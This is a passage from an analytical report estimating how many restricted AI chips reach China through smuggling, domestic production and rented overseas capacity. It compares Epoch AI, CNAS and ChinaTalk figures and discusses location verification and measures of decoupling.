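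The average shipment was worth $268,000, close to the price of one H100 server. The $13.4 million total is only 0.4% of the gap that Juniewicz found, but the two figures don't contradict each other, because C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents explicitly named. It would have missed a server declared as "computer parts", a shipment whose description left out the model, and anything that moved through a country whose shipment records aren't for sale. The total is therefore a minimum, provided the documents describe the goods correctly. It can't be reliably scaled up, because nobody knows what share of smuggled shipments have documents that name the chip model.

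C4ADS also looked for buyers in Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were often a small part of contracts worth millions, so a search by contract title would probably miss them. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) also used procurement records. These records include the buyer's name, but they cover public institutions, not the internet companies that buy most of China's AI chips.

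Even detailed shipping records may not identify the supplier an investigator is looking for. In *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates using public sources, traced a shipment from Malaysia to China and identified the airline and the apparent freight forwarder, but could not identify the Malaysian supplier.

### Estimating the total from known cases

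In its April 2026 report, *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI uses indictments and press investigations instead of trade statistics. It makes two estimates, one of chips leaving legal supply chains and one of chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with 12 alleged cases that add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two of them account for almost 90%:

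- **Supermicro.** US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company, which Epoch AI equates to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly puts only $510 million of servers in China, although it also alleges that most of what the intermediary ordered went there. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion arrived.
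- **Megaspeed.** This Singapore cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would provide about 111,000 H100e. Some could have been in storage or transit, so Epoch AI allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

Epoch AI then lowers its estimate to account for false or exaggerated reports, centrally assuming that reports are 80% accurate, and raises it to account for undiscovered cases. Its central guess is that 25% of diversion has been discovered. Estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced this choice. The guess is higher than the rates for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

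The report runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the resulting total. Simple arithmetic comes close to its answer. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the other ten cases gives about 191,000 H100e. The 80% accuracy discount lowers this to 153,000. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

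| Share of diversion that has come to light | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the input with the least evidence. The report gives the range for this rate as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note.

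The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found almost 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric means of those endpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the estimated total is about 146,000. A few very large sellers could push it much higher. One company reportedly sold nearly $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025.

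The resale estimate for 2024 and 2025 together has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, and reaches 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The blended interval is narrower than either original interval partly because averaging tends to cancel errors. That narrowing is justified only to the extent that the errors are independent, and they are not entirely independent here, because the two estimates share five cases and both rely on press reports. If journalists tend to believe smugglers who exaggerate their sales, both estimates will be too high.

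New evidence on Megaspeed may raise the diversion estimate. An indictment unsealed in December 2026 accuses the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf (Scripps News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The scheme was allegedly worth billions of dollars (Farrell, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Counting all 50,000 missing processors, instead of half, would raise the simple estimate above from 610,000 to about 790,000 H100e. But these are allegations, and a large new case could also mean that investigators detect more smuggling than Epoch AI assumed, which would lower the estimate.

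### How independent are the estimates?

In an earlier estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). Its simulation covers small purchases through resellers and larger ones through cloud companies that act as fronts.

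CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have yet, and several may advertise the same batch.

ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results, adding CNAS's 2024 figures to ChinaTalk's 2025 figures for the cumulative row:

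| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Chips, cumulative | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100e, cumulative | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% interval for cumulative H100e | 194,000–1.3 million | 294,000–1.6 million |

The yearly figures don't add up exactly to the cumulative ones because they are medians of skewed distributions.

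About half of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates of the computing power smuggled in 2025 comes from Epoch AI counting more chips, and the rest from its assumption that a larger share of them were powerful. Epoch AI estimates that the average chip smuggled that year provided 1.7 H100e, compared with 1.4 in ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch AI assumes that roughly half were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The Supermicro indictment and reports from Chinese sellers support Epoch AI on this point.

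The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure. Epoch AI took its range for the number of sellers in 2024, and most of its range for their sales, from CNAS. All three also draw, directly or through CNAS, on much of the same reporting from 2024, including coverage of a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. If CNAS misjudged the typical seller's volume, the error would carry over to the other two estimates. The diversion half of Epoch AI's estimate is the most independent part, since the largest cases behind it came to light after CNAS published.

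The trade data provide a better check because they share almost no inputs with the simulations. Juniewicz's gap for 2024–25 would account for about 14–27% of Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e. That share seems plausible for a single route, but it does little to narrow down the total, because a Malaysian flow of that size would also be compatible with an estimate of 300,000 or a million.

### Finding out where the chips are

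All of these methods infer a chip's location from paperwork or reports. The manufacturer can sometimes help by saying where it shipped a server, but only after somebody has found the server. After a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*.

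Location verification would use signals from the chips themselves, rather than trade records, to determine where they are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, compares verification methods by whether regulators can verify the result, how accurate and secure it is, and whether they can repeat it. It favors using pings, short messages that require an immediate reply, and physical inspections when a reply looks wrong.

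A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a ping and times the answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip's distance *d* from the landmark can't exceed

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2

where *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *d* is in kilometers. If a chip answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometers away. Shanghai is more than 3,500 kilometers away, so a chip there would need at least 35 milliseconds. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a different computer could answer for it.

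In this test, a fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply at all. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the test also reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored, which is presumably when many of the diverted ones are rerouted.

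CSET expects the cost to be manageable but not trivial, and sees the main benefits as leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. It warns that the shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that a single body track where each chip should be, even after a resale. Without such a register, a regulator might learn that a chip is in Johor but not whether it belongs there. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the Commerce Department's existing export filings show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today.

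Location checks could also improve estimates of total smuggling by replacing the guessed detection rate with a measurement. Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator pings a random sample of 500 of the 400,000 chips sold to a region, and that 470 are in the right place, 10 are elsewhere and 20 don't respond. Depending on how many of the unresponsive chips have been moved, between 2% and 6% of the sample is out of place, which implies 8,000 to 24,000 of the 400,000, before allowing for sampling error. The upper figure is three times the lower one, whereas Epoch AI's detection rates of 10% and 80% lead to totals that differ by a factor of eight.

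Inspectors could narrow the range further by visiting the 20 chips that didn't respond. They would have to check that the machines work, not just count them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China.

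## Access that leaves no import record

Even a perfect count of China's imports, smuggled chips included, would miss many of the chips and machines that Chinese companies can use. A fab can buy an etching machine from a company in Beijing, or keep running a Dutch machine from 2019. A developer can train a model on Huawei's chips, or on Nvidia chips that never leave Malaysia. Researchers need different evidence for each kind of access, and the results are hard to add together.

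### Chinese toolmakers' sales

Naura, the Chinese toolmaker with the broadest range of products, had revenue of 27.14 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion yuan in all of 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* takes these figures from a Nikkei analysis of company filings and covers three other toolmakers as well:

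| Company | Period | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | First nine months of 2025 | 27.14 billion yuan | not given |
| AMEC | 2025 | 12.4 billion yuan | 36.6% |
| Piotech | First nine months of 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan | nearly 100% |
| ACM Research | 2025 | $901 million | 15% |

Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, reports that nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9–49.1% in the first half of 2026. Naura's grew by 25%, according to Li (2026), in *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*. Many of these companies may still have lost market share to foreign toolmakers if China's equipment imports rose by about 50% in the first nine months of 2026, as People's Daily Online reported.

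Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market vary widely. The House Select Committee on the CCP puts it at 14% in 2023, up from 6% in 2020. Caixin's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025) cites the Chinese brokerage Huatai Securities, which estimated 21% for the second quarter of 2025 and forecast 23% for the full year. Tom's Hardware cites a DIGITIMES figure of about 35% for 2025, up from 25% in 2024.

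The DIGITIMES figure supposedly covers all equipment in use at Chinese fabs, but that is hard to believe if the share is by value. If the equipment in Chinese fabs grew by 30% in 2025, Chinese machines would have had to make up 68% of the additions to raise their share from 25% to 35%. China imported $51.1 billion of equipment that year, so Chinese toolmakers would have needed about $110 billion in domestic sales, when the world market was $135 billion. The 35% may be a share of the number of machines, or of new purchases only.

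Company revenue gives a rough check on the other estimates. If Naura and Piotech kept up the same pace in the last quarter of 2025, the four companies in the table had revenue of about $8.4 billion that year. That is 14% of the combined value of their sales and China's imports. For a 23% share, Chinese toolmakers would need about $15 billion in sales, so those outside the table would have to have sold almost $7 billion, which is possible but quite a lot. A 35% share of spending would require more than $27 billion in sales.

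This check has errors in both directions. Some of the four companies' revenue comes from other products or from customers abroad. The import figure also includes components that Chinese toolmakers build into their own machines, so adding imports to the toolmakers' sales counts those components twice.

### Why sales don't prove that a machine works at an advanced node

A fab that buys a Chinese etching machine may use it to make 28 nm chips, to make 7 nm chips, or only to run trials. Piotech's profit fell 27% in the first half of 2025, partly because of the cost of new products that customers were still testing.

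Fabs also have reasons to buy Chinese machines that are worse than foreign ones. China's government requires them to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, and those suppliers are charging less relative to their production costs. ACM Research's gross margin fell by 5.7 percentage points in 2025, and Naura's and AMEC's fell too. Charles Shi of Needham attributes the declines to Chinese toolmakers undercutting one another.

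Even a machine on a 7 nm production line may not be doing 7 nm work. The lowest layers of a chip, which contain the transistors, need much finer patterns than the upper layers of wiring. Suppose 40 of the 100 etching machines on a 7 nm line are Chinese, and those 40 work only on the upper layers. Chinese companies would have supplied 40% of the line's etching machines, but the line couldn't make any 7 nm chips without the 60 foreign ones.

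The most advanced chip a country can make without imports therefore depends on its weakest type of machine, which in China is lithography. Tom's Hardware puts the Chinese share of lithography machines at about 18%, and of EUV machines at zero. Most of the 18% is probably simpler machines, because the Select Committee found in October 2025 that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine. A 2015 government roadmap had called for immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

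Repeat orders from an advanced fab, or a fab's formal approval of a machine for a particular step, would be better evidence than a first sale. The Committee cites reports that a chipmaker with operations in the United States certified ACM Research's machines for its production line. This certification is more informative than ACM's revenue, although the Committee doesn't say which node the line makes.

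### Equipment already in the fabs

China imported about $143 billion of chipmaking equipment from 2023 to 2025, and most of it should work for many more years. Analysts can estimate the stock from annual purchases:

*K*ₜ = (1 − *d*) × *K*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ

*K* is the value of the equipment on site at the end of year *t*, *I* is the value of new equipment, and *d* is the share of the old stock that wears out or goes to scrap each year.

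The result depends heavily on *d*, the share of the stock lost each year, which nobody publishes. If a country lost access to all new equipment and *d* was 5%, it would still have 86% of its stock after three years. If toolmakers also stopped servicing their machines and *d* rose to 20%, it would have 51%. Both rates are invented, but they show why banning servicing as well as sales could reduce output faster than banning sales alone.

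The Select Committee says that fabs can't keep their production lines competitive without continuing support from toolmakers. According to Tom's Hardware, the MATCH Act would ban the servicing of certain hard-to-replace machines anywhere in China, and analysts at Bernstein warned that this could make maintenance in Chinese fabs nearly impossible. That may be too pessimistic, since fabs could take parts from idle machines or hire Chinese repair companies. Neither would show up in import data or in foreign toolmakers' service revenue, so outsiders would probably have to judge from the fabs' output whether maintenance was continuing.

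### Huawei's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much larger because Nvidia's chips are several times as powerful. Huawei's chips would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia. With the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the share would be about 6%.

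No customs office counts these chips. Epoch AI instead estimates how much memory Huawei can get, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what limits its production, and works out how many chips that memory can supply:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM from a stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
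| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, although Epoch AI is much less certain about the mix.

These chips depend on foreign parts more than they appear to. About a third of them, the 910Cs, contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. ChinaTalk's figures imply that a 910C provides about 0.77 H100e, and Epoch AI puts the newer 950 at roughly half an H100. At those rates, the 910Cs provide about 370,000 H100e, or 42% of Huawei's total computing power. A teardown also found that the 910C's main processor came from TSMC.

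Huawei's output in 2026 is a poor guide to what it could produce if it lost access to foreign parts. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) this year. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

According to ChinaTalk's figures, AI chips from Chinese companies other than Huawei account for about 200,000 H100e to date, compared with 700,000 for Huawei. Among these other companies, Alibaba's chip unit has sold the most chips, an estimated 470,000, but they provide only about 70,500 H100e. All of these H100e figures are based on rated performance, and Epoch AI expects the gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's to be wider in actual use because Huawei's software is less mature.

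### Computing power rented abroad

A developer in Beijing can send its program and training data over the internet to a data center in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there, and download the result. The developer gets much the same use of the chips as if they were in Beijing, without anyone smuggling them into China. Malaysia's customs records show that the servers were imported and not re-exported, while China has no record of an import.

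Crawford describes two Malaysian examples, based on reports by CBS and The New York Times. The cloud companies Megaspeed and Aolani received servers with restricted Blackwell chips and provided computing services to Alibaba and ByteDance.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is its largest estimate for any source of computing power, and the one it trusts least. ChinaTalk starts with known projects, the largest of which is a data center that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It adds estimates for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based partly on tender documents, and then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered deals. The big American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

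Chinese companies' distance from these chips shouldn't much affect large training runs, because the most important signals travel between chips in the same data center. ChinaTalk doubts that the companies can use the chips for such runs, citing the delay in sending signals over long distances. A reader who commented on the article disagreed for a similar reason and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

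The US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS (2026)). Morrison Foerster says suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, several other countries under US arms embargoes, or Macau.

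"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. A chip's TPP is the number of calculations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. That is less than 0.1% of the computing power ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use abroad.

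The rule adds up the capacity of data centers that operate as a single network, but counts separate ones individually. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers could use 7,000 without passing the threshold at any of them. Data centers that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that don't may face restrictions on future chip purchases.

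It is too early to tell how much computing power Chinese companies will lose. Crawford cites a Reuters report that the new limits could delay some Chinese models, which suggests rented chips matter to their developers. The rule may produce better data, because cloud companies will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. But those records will go to the US government, and outsiders may never see them.

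### Location, ownership and use

Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners explorer puts Chinese companies' estimated share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%, but this measures what they own, not what they can use. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train and run their models on. This is as true of American developers as of Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies.

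The explorer uses company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates to divide sales among buyers. For China it counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, and it leaves out smuggled chips and anything rented abroad. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, all Chinese companies together own less than any one of the leading American cloud companies. Google alone has about 25% of the world total.

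Three estimates can therefore disagree about China's share without any of them being wrong:

| Chips | Epoch AI's customs-based estimate | Epoch AI's ownership estimate | ChinaTalk's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s that a Chinese company bought legally and uses at home | China | China | China |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips in Shanghai | China, if the importer declared them | not counted for China | China |
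| A Malaysian company's chips, rented to a Chinese developer | Malaysia | not counted for China | China |

Ownership is useful for judging who would keep their computing power if governments cut off rentals. Location matters more for judging which government could seize or inspect the chips. Neither is a good measure of how many chips a Chinese developer could use to train a model this month.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

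Reuters reported in early November 2026, citing two unnamed people, that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. AsiaOne reprinted the report as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia had sold these chips legally, but their intended users couldn't yet run them.

US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under US rules the chips have reached China, but a customs border still separates them from companies on the mainland. Many of them may not be usable in Hong Kong either. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips must stay there, but that the territory can't power them. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 600,000 chips would need about 900 megawatts.

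The number of chips shrinks at each stage between a license and a working data center. Crawford cites House committee records showing that the United States approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. Subtracting the 600,000 in Hong Kong from the 879,000 doesn't give the number in use, because the approvals include AMD chips and companies may not have used all their licenses.

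Prices on the mainland suggest that few of the chips were reaching buyers there. At the end of October, a mainland seller offered a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or about $110,000 per chip. One of Reuters' sources said this was about three times the price a year earlier. Demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, but the price probably would not have tripled if buyers had free access to 600,000 chips nearby.

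Hong Kong's trade statistics could help confirm the size of the stockpile. At about $25,600 each, 600,000 H200s are worth around $15 billion. If they entered Hong Kong as ordinary imports, the city's imports of AI hardware should exceed its re-exports by at least that much. They wouldn't appear in the statistics if they were only in transit under a through bill of lading.

Orders are an even weaker sign of access than chips in a warehouse. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Until the cards arrive, they should be included in forecasts of China's computing power but not in estimates of its current capacity.

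### Adding the channels together

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It adds up four sources:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
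| Chips rented or otherwise used abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total almost exactly matches the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends. Adding the ends this way would be right only if all four estimates were too low or too high together. If their errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the 90% range would be closer to 2.2–4.0 million. But ChinaTalk also says it is confident only that the total is within an order of magnitude, a much weaker claim than either range.

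These figures also help explain why published estimates of China's share of the world's computing power differ so much. The shares below use Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million H100e, which ChinaTalk also uses:

| Chips included | Total (H100e) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| The same, plus other Chinese companies' chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
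| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The same, plus chips used abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's ownership figure of just over 5%, and the third is close to its customs-based estimate of about 10%. ChinaTalk took most of the numbers behind the first row from Epoch AI, so the first match isn't independent confirmation.

ChinaTalk's separate estimate of the computing power Chinese companies need was also roughly 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging because the two analysts compared results only after finishing, but with errors this large, some of the agreement must be luck.

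A Chinese official's speech may offer another check. According to a reader of ChinaTalk's article, the official said that China's AI computing power had reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). An H100 performs about one petaflop of 16-bit calculations, so the figure would equal about 1.6 million H100e, not far from the 1.82 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China. If the official meant 8-bit calculations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, it would equal only 0.8 million.

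The same chips can be counted in two of ChinaTalk's categories. For example, an analyst might count all 136,000 processors that Megaspeed imported as chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, and then count the missing 50,000 again as smuggled. This would overstate the total by about 111,000 H100e.

The H200s in Hong Kong could cause a similar error. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its total, and adding all 600,000 would raise the total by about a fifth. But Reuters' sources said small quantities had already reached the mainland through intermediaries. A researcher who has counted the stockpile and then finds some of those chips on sale in Shenzhen could easily count them again as smuggled.

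Adding equipment to chip totals is another mistake, because it counts the same supply at two stages, first as a lithography machine and then as the Huawei chips the machine helps make. Dollar totals can also count foreign HBM twice, once as an import and again in the price of the Huawei chip that contains it. Totals in H100e count it only once, because memory has no H100e rating of its own.

The safest method is to sort chips by location, since a chip can be in only one place at a time, and then record who owns and uses each group. Even then, rented chips are difficult to count because several customers can share them. A Chinese company that rents 3,000 H100s for a third of the hours in a year has the use of about 1,000 on average. Counting all 3,000 as Chinese would be reasonable for judging the largest model the company could train, but would overstate how much computing it did over the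 year. ChinaTalk notes that American customers could presumably use some of the same chips, so countries' shares of accessible computing power can add up to more than 100%.

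## Judging decoupling and the effect of export controls

Decoupling is a lasting fall in two economies' dependence on each other for a technology. Supply estimates don't show whether it is happening, because China can add machines and chips every year and still buy them from the same foreign companies. Even where dependence has clearly fallen, export controls may not be the reason.

### Three common measures

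The simplest measure is a supplier's share of imports:

*s*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ / *M*

Here *M*ᵢ is what a country imports from supplier *i*, and *M* is everything it imports. To measure concentration among suppliers, analysts square the shares and add them up:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

This is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It equals 1 if one supplier provides everything and 0.25 if four suppliers provide equal amounts. The self-sufficiency ratio compares domestic toolmakers' sales at home, *D*, with all the equipment the country buys:

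*R* = *D* / (*D* + *M*)

The first two measures can mislead badly when toolmakers move their factories. In this invented example, in billions of dollars, American toolmakers shift most of their production for one country to Malaysia:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From American toolmakers' US plants | 9 | 5 |
| From American toolmakers' Malaysian plants | 1 | 10 |
| From Japanese toolmakers in Japan | 6 | 9 |
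| From Dutch toolmakers in the Netherlands | 4 | 6 |
| Total imports | 20 | 30 |
| From domestic toolmakers | 2 | 3 |
| United States' share of imports | 45% | 17% |
| American companies' share of imports | 50% | 50% |
| Concentration by country of origin | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Concentration by toolmaker's home country | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Self-sufficiency ratio | 9% | 9% |

American companies still provide half of the imports, even though customs data show the US share collapsing and the country's suppliers appear more diverse. The US government could also restrict the Malaysian machines under the foreign direct product rule. Domestic toolmakers' sales grow by 50% without any gain in self-sufficiency, because the whole market grows just as fast.

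CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, divides the three big American toolmakers' equipment sales to China by all exports of chipmaking machinery from the United States to China. The ratio rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, which is about as large a shift as the rise from 1.1 to 3.0 in the example.

In China's 2023 import data, concentration by country of origin is about 0.15, equivalent to six or seven suppliers of equal size. Counting everything from Singapore and Malaysia as American raises it to 0.23, equivalent to between four and five equal suppliers. That overstates the American share, so the true concentration by company is probably between the two figures.

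Self-sufficiency is hard to measure because nobody has a full count of domestic sales. Allen puts China's self-sufficiency ratio at 9.6% in 2023 but notes that Bernstein estimates 15%. With $42.5 billion of imports, those ratios imply domestic sales of $4.5 billion and $7.5 billion. The ratio also counts a Chinese machine as wholly domestic even if it contains foreign parts. If imported parts made up a third of the machines' value, the lower estimate would fall to about 6.4%.

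A small share of supply can also hide a serious dependence. China supplies just over 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), but it has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. If China stopped exporting those, the 5% figure would understate the damage.

Researchers have also looked for decoupling in patents, which reflect knowledge rather than purchases. In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) measure decoupling and dependence separately, because two countries can become more integrated while one of them depends less on the other. They found that US and Chinese technology became steadily more integrated over the first two decades of the century. In an earlier draft, they found that China's dependence on the United States rose in the first decade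 and fell in the second.

Another patent study, *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), found significant disruption in particular fields but no comprehensive decoupling. The fields where less knowledge flowed into China were mostly different from those where less flowed out, which suggests that different policies were responsible. Neither study can show whether a Chinese fab could run without American machines.

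### Chips inside other goods

Many chips cross borders inside phones, cars and computers, and none of these ratios would count them. They can be traced with input-output tables, which list how much each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own output.

Suppose a carmaker spends 2 cents of every dollar of output on chips and 10 cents on electronic modules, and the module makers spend 30 cents of every dollar on chips. A dollar of cars then contains 2 + 0.10 × 30 = 5 cents of chips. If the modules come from Mexico and their chips from Taiwan, the carmaker depends on Taiwan even if it buys nothing there. Real supply chains have many more stages, so economists add them all up at once. If *A* is the matrix of purchases per dollar of output, the total inputs behind each dollar of final goods are

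*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct purchases, the second covers suppliers' purchases, and so on.

Most input-output tables group chips with computers and other electronics. An OECD working paper, *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, uses newer tables that cover many countries and treat semiconductors as a separate industry.

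In October 2026, Epoch AI's Daniel Carey traced chips through input-output tables and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. He modeled both a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling. China's greater exposure is unsurprising, since its factories put so many of the world's chips into finished goods. The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as exposure. If a chip shortage stops a Chinese factory from assembling phones, the factory loses work and American customers may go without phones. A measure based on production attributes more of that loss to China than one based on consumption.

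As a loose comparison, Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost China 11% of its GDP in the first year and the United States 6.6%, a ratio of 1.7. A war would disrupt far more than chips, so this lower ratio doesn't contradict Epoch AI's.

Input-output estimates usually assume that industries use inputs in fixed proportions and that a dollar's worth of one chip is as good as a dollar's worth of another. But a car factory that lacks a one-dollar chip may have to stop, while a factory that lacks a more expensive chip might find a substitute. The 2.7 also describes a single point in time, so judging whether the two economies were decoupling would require the same calculation for several years.

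### The missing counterfactual

Allen thinks that export controls probably caused American toolmakers to ship more of their machines to China from outside the US. The timing fits, since his ratio nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024 while the rules tightened. But the companies also expanded in Southeast Asia because their US plants couldn't meet demand, and nobody can observe how much they would have shipped from there without the controls.

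Some studies fill this gap with assumptions. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, models scenarios in which US chip companies lose 10% of their revenue from China, and eventually all of it. These scenarios can be useful for planning, but they aren't evidence that export controls caused the losses, because ITIF assumed the losses.

A better approach is to find a group that the controls didn't affect and see how it changed over the same period. Economists call this difference in differences:

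effect = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

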